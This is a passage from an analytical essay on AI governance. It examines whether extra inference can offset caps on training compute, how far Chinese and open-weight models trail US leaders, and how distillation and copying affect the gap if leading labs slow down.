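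Ord then compares inference with reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much inference compute raised scores from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised them only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth a threefold increase in inference. Pretraining is much harder to replace. He estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take roughly 1,000 times as much inference. If he is right, companies would need far less extra inference to work around a cap on reinforcement learning than a cap on pretraining.

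Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls this evidence thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and reinforcement learning methods have probably improved since. Epoch also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference made possible before, so inference cannot replace training for those tasks. Redwood Research disputes the broader claim that progress depends on ever more expensive answers. It compared the cost of AI work with the cost of human work on the longest tasks that successive models complete half the time. The ratio had not risen as the tasks grew longer, which suggests that heavier spending per task has not been the main source of progress so far. Companies could still spend more per task under a cap, but that approach would be less familiar to them.

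### What longer answers do to training thresholds

Rules that single out models by their training compute assume that it roughly indicates what a model can do. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the inference compute would perform almost as well as one trained with 10^27.

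*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses public benchmark results to test whether more computing power spent on serving can make up for less spent on training. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations. He grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they used to complete each test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful because a model below the threshold can't reach arbitrarily high performance just by using more tokens.

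Ruiloba Portilla overestimates how much extra serving compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is also usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as in the standard recipe, generating 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.5 times the operations.

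The correction changes the price of a cap considerably. For a company that starts from its cheapest mix and has to cut training tenfold, the total bill would rise as follows:

| Extra inference needed | Basis | Rise in total bill |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | His token counts, adjusted for model size | 2.8-fold |
| 10-fold | Equal exchange (*a* = *b*) | 5-fold |
| 14-fold | His token counts | 6.7-fold |
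| 25-fold | His stated figure | 10.5-fold |

The 10-fold row is the assumption used in the formula above. The other three rows come from one score on one test, and many of the training figures behind them are estimates. The fivefold rise is a reasonable middle value, but the true value could easily be half or twice that.

How well serving compute replaces training compute also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one larger and trained with about nine times as much compute. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. When the model with more training compute also gains more from extra tokens, giving both models more inference widens the gap, and the simple formula with fixed *a* and *b* no longer holds.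 The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests, which are closer to what a pacing agreement is about.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, seems to support Ord's view. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 training operations, below the European threshold of 10^25. But DeepSeek also trained its model differently, so the match can't be attributed to inference alone.

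Ruiloba Portilla is more concerned about inference that produces training data, because the cost of generating good reasoning is falling rapidly. His median estimate is that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given score falls 73-fold a year. This figure depends heavily on how the data are analyzed. A weighted average of the same data gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying group. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls only 5- to 10-fold a year. Even the lowest of these rates would soon make it affordable to generate far more training data, but we can't tell from any of them whether laboratories are running the loop that Ord describes.

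### Who can better afford the substitution?

The leader can better afford it across a whole business, but a cap also takes more away from the leader. The reason is traffic. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that the best balance depends on how many times a company expects to run its model. Training is a one-off cost, so a company with many customers should train more in order to make each answer cheaper. With *a* = *b*, a hundred times the traffic justifies ten times the training and a tenth of the compute per answer. In this invented example, both companies offer the same capability:

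| | Follower | Leader without a cap | Leader capped at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Training compute | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Inference per answer | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total compute | 2 | 20 | 101 |
| Total compute per answer | 2 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

The cap doesn't raise the follower's costs, because the follower would not have used more training compute than the cap allows. The leader's costs rise fivefold, and its cost advantage per answer shrinks from tenfold to twofold. The remaining advantage comes from spreading its training costs over more answers.

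Whether the leader can afford to use more inference depends partly on what it charges. Serving cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so using ten times the inference on every answer would cost $1.50 per dollar of revenue at the same prices. Companies would more likely reserve the extra compute for hard questions and charge for it, as OpenAI did when it charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference. The supply of chips is a tighter limit than money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, so giving some customers longer answers means turning others away.

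Followers have less computing power for both training and serving. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Followers' models may also stop benefiting from extra inference compute sooner if they have had less training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), however, argues that if inference substitutes for training in the way Villalobos and Atkinson describe, leaders who spend heavily on inference compute will face the same diminishing returns as in training, and cheaper models will still approach theirs. The paper acknowledges that inference may turn out to be different in kind, in which case this argument would not hold.

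The cost of extra serving compute hardly matters to leaders or followers when they use it for a small number of valuable tasks. A follower can give its model ten or a hundred times the usual compute on a few problems without paying to do the same for millions of users. A leader can do this inside its own laboratory, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected AI companies to use boosted models to speed up their own research. Unless an agreement also limits internal use, substitution will be cheapest in AI research, the activity that pacing is meant to slow.

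## How far behind are the followers, and what do they take from the leaders?

In 2026, Chinese AI laboratories were probably six to eight months behind the leading American companies, although published estimates range from under four months to a year. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged by about as much, since Chinese laboratories make many of the best ones. The followers stayed this close with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, and some had much less. They make some progress on their own, but they also copy the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. They would gain less from this if the leaders slowed down.

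### What the measurements show

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's research page, *Open-weight models*, gives longer lags for two narrower skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models' ability to hack computer systems, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests Chinese models on a wider range of subjects. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China as a whole six to seven months behind.

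| Estimate | Follower | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five fields, some unpublished | 8 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 |
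| ChinaTalk | Chinese laboratories | Overall estimate | 6 to 7 |
| AI Futures Project | China | Overall estimate | 4 to 8 |
| Amodei | Chinese models | His own judgement | rarely more than 6 to 12 |

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. UK AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap on its tests had narrowed.

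A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the strongest American models. In the simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11, but the American models reached step 28.5. In another test, which used 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

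### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from where each group starts counting. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which no closed model was clearly better than the follower's current best. UK AISI and CAISI count from the release of the closed model that the follower has matched, which is an earlier date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). It was eight months behind counting from the release of GPT-5, but five counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

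Epoch also treats a near tie as catching up. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch required a higher score, its average lag would grow from four months to six. The eight-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

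The choice of tests matters at least as much. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, according to CAISI. On a set of tests that CAISI committed to before seeing any results, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA Diamond, a published set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%.

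Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers do so more aggressively. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes use outside hosting companies that run open models badly.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gets one of the shortest lags by using an index of mostly public tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from only 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. A company can be three months behind the model it has just matched and still face a much stronger competitor.

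None of these tests covers models that leaders withhold from the public. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and Epoch leaves out models without enough public results. So the true lead is probably somewhat longer than Epoch's four months. A lead of six to eight months fits most of the evidence, including Epoch's figure under the stricter rule.

The lag has also changed over time. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model within about four months. Followers can therefore produce a new kind of model sooner than a much larger one.

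### How large the compute gap is

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI outspent them by even more. The gap is probably smaller for research alone, because the two followers spend so little on serving. They are also small companies, so the ratio is weak evidence about Chinese giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

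A similar ratio appears between individual models. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was released less than six months later. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation and scored less than 2 points higher on the ECI. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

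The compute ratio between countries depends on policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls on chip exports, cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under such controls. It also cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Huawei forecast covers new chips from one company in each country, not the chips that Chinese laboratories already have or can rent abroad.

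Epoch's researchers guess that the overall compute gap between the United States and China hasn't changed much so far, which may be why the capability gap hasn't either. They think it could widen over the next two or three years, as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between the two countries' AI may already be widening.

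### Can followers invent better methods?

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up if it uses that compute ten times as efficiently. Epoch AI considers three ways to do that, the first of which is to invent better methods. An invention narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

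Scarce compute gives followers a reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek has found several. One of its methods compresses what a model stores about earlier text, so serving the model takes less memory. Another, used in reinforcement learning, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, so training doesn't need a separate model to predict how good an attempt should be. Followers can also take more risks with a training run, because a failed run costs them far less than it would cost a leader.

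But finding new methods takes compute too. Researchers have to test whether an idea still works at larger scale, and a company with more chips can test more ideas. Some inventions favour the leaders because they save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. One example is the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Leaders also pay early-career researchers more, with salaries of around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch still finds a roughly twofold difference after adjusting for living costs.

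Epoch concludes that followers are unlikely to invent new methods much faster than leaders and may well be slower. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute. Both companies had a lot of compute, but that doesn't prove these inventions needed it.

### Can followers copy the leaders' methods?

Followers can copy a method without paying for all the failed experiments behind it. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a method from what a company publishes. Even learning that something is possible may be enough, because other laboratories then know the effort is worthwhile.

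A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew the program's general design but not the details of its training. Its version used roughly half as much compute and scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Reasoning models spread faster, with several laboratories following OpenAI's o1 within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, other leaders can copy at least as fast as followers.

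Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day a leader released it, training a model with it might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, so copying hasn't removed the need to experiment.

Leaders also copy from followers, especially from open-weight models, whose developers often explain their methods. Staff move in both directions. Epoch doubts that followers benefit enough from copying, compared with leaders, to offset a tenfold difference in compute. It cites a study of companies in general, which found that when others working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor measure of progress in AI, but the result suggests a modest benefit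 from other companies' research.

### What followers gain from distillation

Distillation, in the loose sense now common, means having a strong model produce many answers and training another model on them. A follower only needs to be able to use the strong model. The answers show the weaker model how to work through problems that it would otherwise have to solve by trial and error.

DeepSeek did this openly with its own reasoning model, R1. It trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 of R1's answers. At around 5,000 tokens each, that comes to 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions that developers use in pretraining. Epoch lists the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a set of easier competition problems) and GPQA:

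| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored less than 5 points below R1 on MATH, but more than 20 points below it on the other two tests. Anyone who tested only the easier mathematics would think it nearly as good as R1. The losses grow quickly below that size, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad abilities.

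How much compute distillation saves also depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less for a given MATH score. For a broad range of abilities, Epoch relies on two indirect comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was only one of the techniques its developers used. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation lets followers reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute. That would narrow a tenfold gap considerably but not close it.

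Distillation can't replace all of a follower's own training. A model usually learns to reason in many settings through large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so a follower still has to build the tasks and graders and pay for the computation. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI's smaller models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

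A leader can limit distillation by withholding its strongest model or restricting who may use it. However, it loses sales by doing so, and it doesn't stop followers from training on answers they have already collected.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. It alleges that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have had 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks this amount of data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

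Anthropic's *2028* says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access rules and systematically harvest answers. OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too. All three companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic uses the charge to argue for new laws and tighter chip controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's pacing plan also includes measures against unauthorised distillation.

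Some support comes from outside these companies. Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that described distillation as a "back door" that Chinese laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. The US government has made similar accusations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The article suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. American companies block many hacking requests in their public models, so a follower would have few good answers to copy. But a company with little compute, or little interest in hacking, might get the same weak results without distilling anything.

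Evidence from the models themselves is ambiguous. One analysis, which compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give this method, and it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven of the assumptions in Anthropic's paper. The first is that the next two years will decide the competition. That objection concerns Anthropic's case for acting quickly and leaves open whether the distillation happened. It probably did on some scale, since distillation is cheap and useful, but the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies they describe.

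Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of getting around chip controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which current US rules don't prevent because they cover chip sales but not remote use. Chips obtained in these ways narrow the compute gap, so they would help a follower even if it had nothing to copy.

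### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

Followers have another advantage, which is that they arrive later. Better methods and data steadily reduce the training compute needed to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. If a follower can use those improvements, a tenfold compute gap turns into a delay:

months of delay = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

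A "tenfold fall" here means that the same capability needs a tenth as much compute a year later. The formula holds the follower's own compute constant, so a follower that is also buying chips would catch up sooner.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay from a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability vary widely. A team at MIRI puts it at 16- to 60-fold, which other researchers contest. A simple comparison of two models gives a much lower rate. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in early 2023 and scored 126 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 at the end of 2024 and scored 133. That is a sixfold reduction in 21 months, or just under threefold a year. This rate is a minimum, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better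 model and could presumably have matched GPT-4 with less compute.

Epoch AI's data allow another rough estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 and a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days apart in August 2025. GPT-5 took about 13 times as much training compute and scored 9 points higher, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to about 8 points at the time. In the year to December 2025, DeepSeek's scores rose from 133 to 146, while its models' training compute grew by only about a quarter. Subtracting the effect of that extra compute leaves about 12.5 points, equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute.

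This result is within MIRI's range, but it depends heavily on the compute estimate and the period measured. If GPT-5 took half as much compute as Epoch estimates, the 30-fold gain falls to about 12-fold. Most of the rise came in the first five months, when DeepSeek introduced reasoning. Between May and December 2025, its models gained only 4 points, equivalent to a gain of about tenfold a year. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so some of the compute saved in training is used in serving instead.

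The choice of period may therefore explain part of the dispute, because the rate is very high in a year that includes a breakthrough such as reasoning and lower in a quieter year. DeepSeek's year also shows that a follower can keep pace without matching the leaders' training runs. DeepSeek's score rose by 13 points, while OpenAI's best score rose by about 11 between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 a year later.

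### Which progress depends on the leader

The falling cost of old capabilities depends partly on what the leaders do. DeepSeek's best year, for example, depended on reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced first. Any measured rate of catching up therefore reflects both a follower's own work and what it takes from others.

ChinaTalk calls the advantage of following closely "drafting", after the way a cyclist faces less wind behind another rider. Drafting includes distillation, copying proven methods, buying the same training tasks and data more cheaply, and theft. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting, instead of 6 to 7. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which also suggests that China benefits from following.

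If both of ChinaTalk's figures are right and the compute gap is tenfold, the formula implies that the compute needed for an old capability now falls about 70-fold a year for Chinese laboratories, and would fall about 8-fold a year without drafting. The exact numbers are unreliable because a small change in the lag changes the rate a great deal. Still, they suggest that followers would keep improving quickly on their own, though much more slowly than they do today.

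The different kinds of help would not all disappear together:

| What the follower uses | What it needs from the leader |
|---|---|
| Answers to train on | Access to a model that is stronger than its own |
| Leaders' models as research assistants | Access to existing models |
| Leaders' methods | New discoveries that become known outside |
| Proof that an approach works | A release or announcement |
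| Its own inventions and public research | Nothing |
| More chips | Nothing, although export controls may limit the supply |

The first two rows depend on serving models rather than training them. A leader that stopped training but kept selling access to its best model would still supply followers with answers and research help. Those answers would lose their value only as the followers' own models approached the same level. Followers would run out of new methods to copy sooner if the leader also stopped its experiments, though they could still work through discoveries they hadn't yet copied.

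If a leader kept training but withheld its new models, followers would have nothing new to distil, while the leader's researchers could use the unreleased models to speed up their own work. Epoch AI thinks this internal use could widen the capability gap in the next few years even if the compute gap stays the same. Tests of public models would not detect any such widening.

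## When leaders slow their training, does the gap narrow or widen?

If an agreement slows the leaders but leaves some followers free to continue, the gap will probably narrow in points. It will narrow less than the leaders' slowdown alone would suggest, because followers will have less to copy and will slow down too. For this reason, the AI Futures Project expects China, which now trails by four to eight months, to need about a year to catch up after a complete American halt. For the gap to widen, leaders would probably also have to make their models and methods much harder to copy or steal.

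### The argument that followers catch up

President Trump argues that slowing down would let China catch up rapidly, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models have already largely erased the American advantage in quality, though others reply that good test scores don't make up for a shortage of chips.

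Amodei accepts much of this reasoning. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the objection that China would "just jump ahead" if American laws slowed American companies "absolutely correct". In his pacing essay, he therefore limits how far the leaders can slow down. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. That limit would vary, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

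By the simplest estimate, the gap narrows by the length of the leader's pause. If a follower is eight months behind and the leader stops for six months, the follower ends up two months behind. This assumes that the follower keeps training, that its progress doesn't slow when the leader stops advancing, and that the leader gains nothing useful from the pause.

China would probably not slow down, at least at first. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might copy American restraint because it also wants AI development to be safe. But Beijing responded to the calls for a slowdown by accusing the companies of "fearmongering", so an agreement can't rely on China doing so.

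The argument also applies only to rules that hold back training. Astral Codex Ten points out that the main safety bills ask companies to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find, all of which is fairly cheap. A company could do these things without losing much of its lead.

Critics also disagree about what the lead achieves. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks that China is already ahead in open-weight models and that Amodei's plan would make this worse, because nobody can recall a model once it is available to download. Bauschard responds to the broader alarm by arguing that a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to another, for example if one side's hacking tools defeat the other's defences. A lead of a few points on a general index may not do that. He also warns that an overwhelming American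 lead could provoke China to act before the advantage became permanent.

### The argument that followers slow down too

MTS Live's *America First* points out a tension in the usual case against pacing. People who say China would overtake a slower United States often also say Chinese laboratories progress by copying American models. If the second claim is right, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too. MTS Live admits that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much each foreign model depends on American work.

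The AI Futures Project applies the same argument to both theft and copying. ChinaTalk expects China to gain less from "drafting" if the leaders slow down, and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. On that view, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty.

ChinaTalk's case relies heavily on an estimate by IFP. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that unauthorised distillation reduces that lead by about half. ChinaTalk notes that other estimates of the distillation effect are similar on average but vary widely.

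IFP's estimate also suggests why a cut in compute might shrink the lead less than people expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. A leader that gave up half its compute would lose about three months of its 13-month lead. If distillation halves the lead in both cases, the actual lead would fall from about 6.5 months to 5.

That calculation understates how much strict rules would shrink the lead, because they cut research compute much more than total compute. Suppose the leaders now use 60% of their compute for research and Chinese laboratories use 85%. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that would leave American companies only 5% for research on capabilities. The two sides would then have about the same research compute, and the leaders would rely on their existing models and know-how to stay ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits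 on compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. That is plausible for a moderate limit, but doubtful for one this severe if it lasted for years.

### How much of the followers' progress is their own?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best recent evidence that followers can do a lot by themselves. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier. Days later Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Early assessments put the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models.

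Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits much of this to good execution and motivation. It adds that AI use took off later in China, so Chinese labs can use more of their small supply of compute for training.

This evidence doesn't show how fast Moonshot would have moved if American companies had stood still. Good engineers can both copy and invent, and a finished model doesn't show how much of each went into it. The earlier evidence on copying suggests that followers probably don't invent faster than leaders, so without leaders to copy, they would likely progress more slowly than leaders do now. Their pace is unlikely to be near zero, since they have skilled researchers, growing data centres and access to public research.

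A constant lag also doesn't show whether the gap would narrow or widen if the leader slowed down. A follower that stays eight months behind could be doing all its own work or copying most of it, and the two cases look the same until the leader changes speed.

### A model of the gap

A small model makes the disagreement exact. Let *a* be the number of ECI points a year that a follower would gain by itself, and let *s* measure how much it gains from being behind, through distillation, copied methods and theft. Then:

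follower's gain per year = *a* + *s* × gap

If the leader gains *r* points a year, the gap changes by *r* − *a* − *s* × gap. It settles where this is zero:

settled gap = (*r* − *a*) ÷ *s*

The follower has more to copy when the gap is larger, so it speeds up until it matches the leader's pace, and if the gap shrinks, it slows and falls further behind.

Suppose, to illustrate the model, that the leader gains 15 points a year, with *a* = 5 and *s* = 1. The gap then settles at 10 points, or eight months of the leader's progress. By Epoch AI's scores, the best American model and DeepSeek's best model were about 7 points apart in December 2025, with wide margins of error on both scores.

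Now the leader halts. On the first day the follower still gains 15 points a year, 5 by itself and 10 from copying. When the gap is down to 5 points, it gains only 10 a year. As it draws level it has almost nothing left to copy, and its pace falls towards 5. The time it needs is:

years to catch up = (1 ÷ *s*) × ln(1 + *s* × gap ÷ *a*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives ln(3), or 1.1 years (about 13 months). The first 5 points take five months and the last 5 take more than eight.

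In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls the eight-month lag the backward-looking gap and the 13-month wait the forward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, so it is much less certain.

The forecast depends mostly on how much progress the follower can make by itself. In every row below, the follower starts 10 points behind and keeps pace with a leader gaining 15 points a year. The rows differ only in where the follower's progress comes from.

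| Follower's own progress (*a*) | Spillover rate (*s*) | Months to catch up after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 23 |

The simple subtraction corresponds to the top row, where the follower copies nothing. If Chinese laboratories mostly copy, the result should be nearer the bottom of the table.

### Is a year the right estimate?

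The AI Futures Project gives its figure of about a year without a calculation, but the model shows what would have to be true for it to be right. If the lag is now six months, the middle of the group's range, a one-year wait implies that China's own pace is about a fifth of the American one. A lag of eight months implies about two fifths. A lag of four months implies only about 6%, which is hard to believe of laboratories that can build Kimi K3. The estimate is therefore most plausible if the lag is towards the top of the range.

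IFP's figures give a similar answer using a different method. They imply that China would reach today's American level about 13 months after the United States did if unaided, and about 6.5 months after if it kept the full benefit of distillation. After a halt, Chinese laboratories could keep distilling existing models for a while, with diminishing gains, so the delay should fall between the two. I would not treat this as independent confirmation, because both groups rely on the same scarce evidence about distillation.

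A year is also roughly the most time the United States could gain by stopping alone. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and expects an international agreement to provide much more. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. The United States might gain the first year without China's participation, but probably not the second.

Stopping for the whole period would use up the entire lead, so a shorter halt is more realistic. In the example with *a* = 5 and *s* = 1, a six-month halt cuts the gap from 10 points to about 4, rather than the 2.5 that simple subtraction would give. When the leader resumes its old pace, the gap grows again and is back to almost 8 points a year later. This partly answers the objection that an early slowdown wastes a lead that will be more valuable later, because some of the lead comes back if the leader has time to recover it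 before the dangerous stage arrives.

### Slowing down while improving security

Most pacing proposals would slow the leaders rather than stop them. Take a follower that copies more quickly, with *s* = 2, while its own progress stays at 5 points a year. The gap behind a leader gaining 15 points a year is then 5 points, or four months. An agreement slows the leader by 30%, to 10.5 points a year. The table shows where the gap settles, depending on what happens to spillover:

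| Leader's pace | Spillover rate (*s*) | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.1 |
| 10.5 | 1.57 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 10.5 | 1.1 | 5 | 5.7 |
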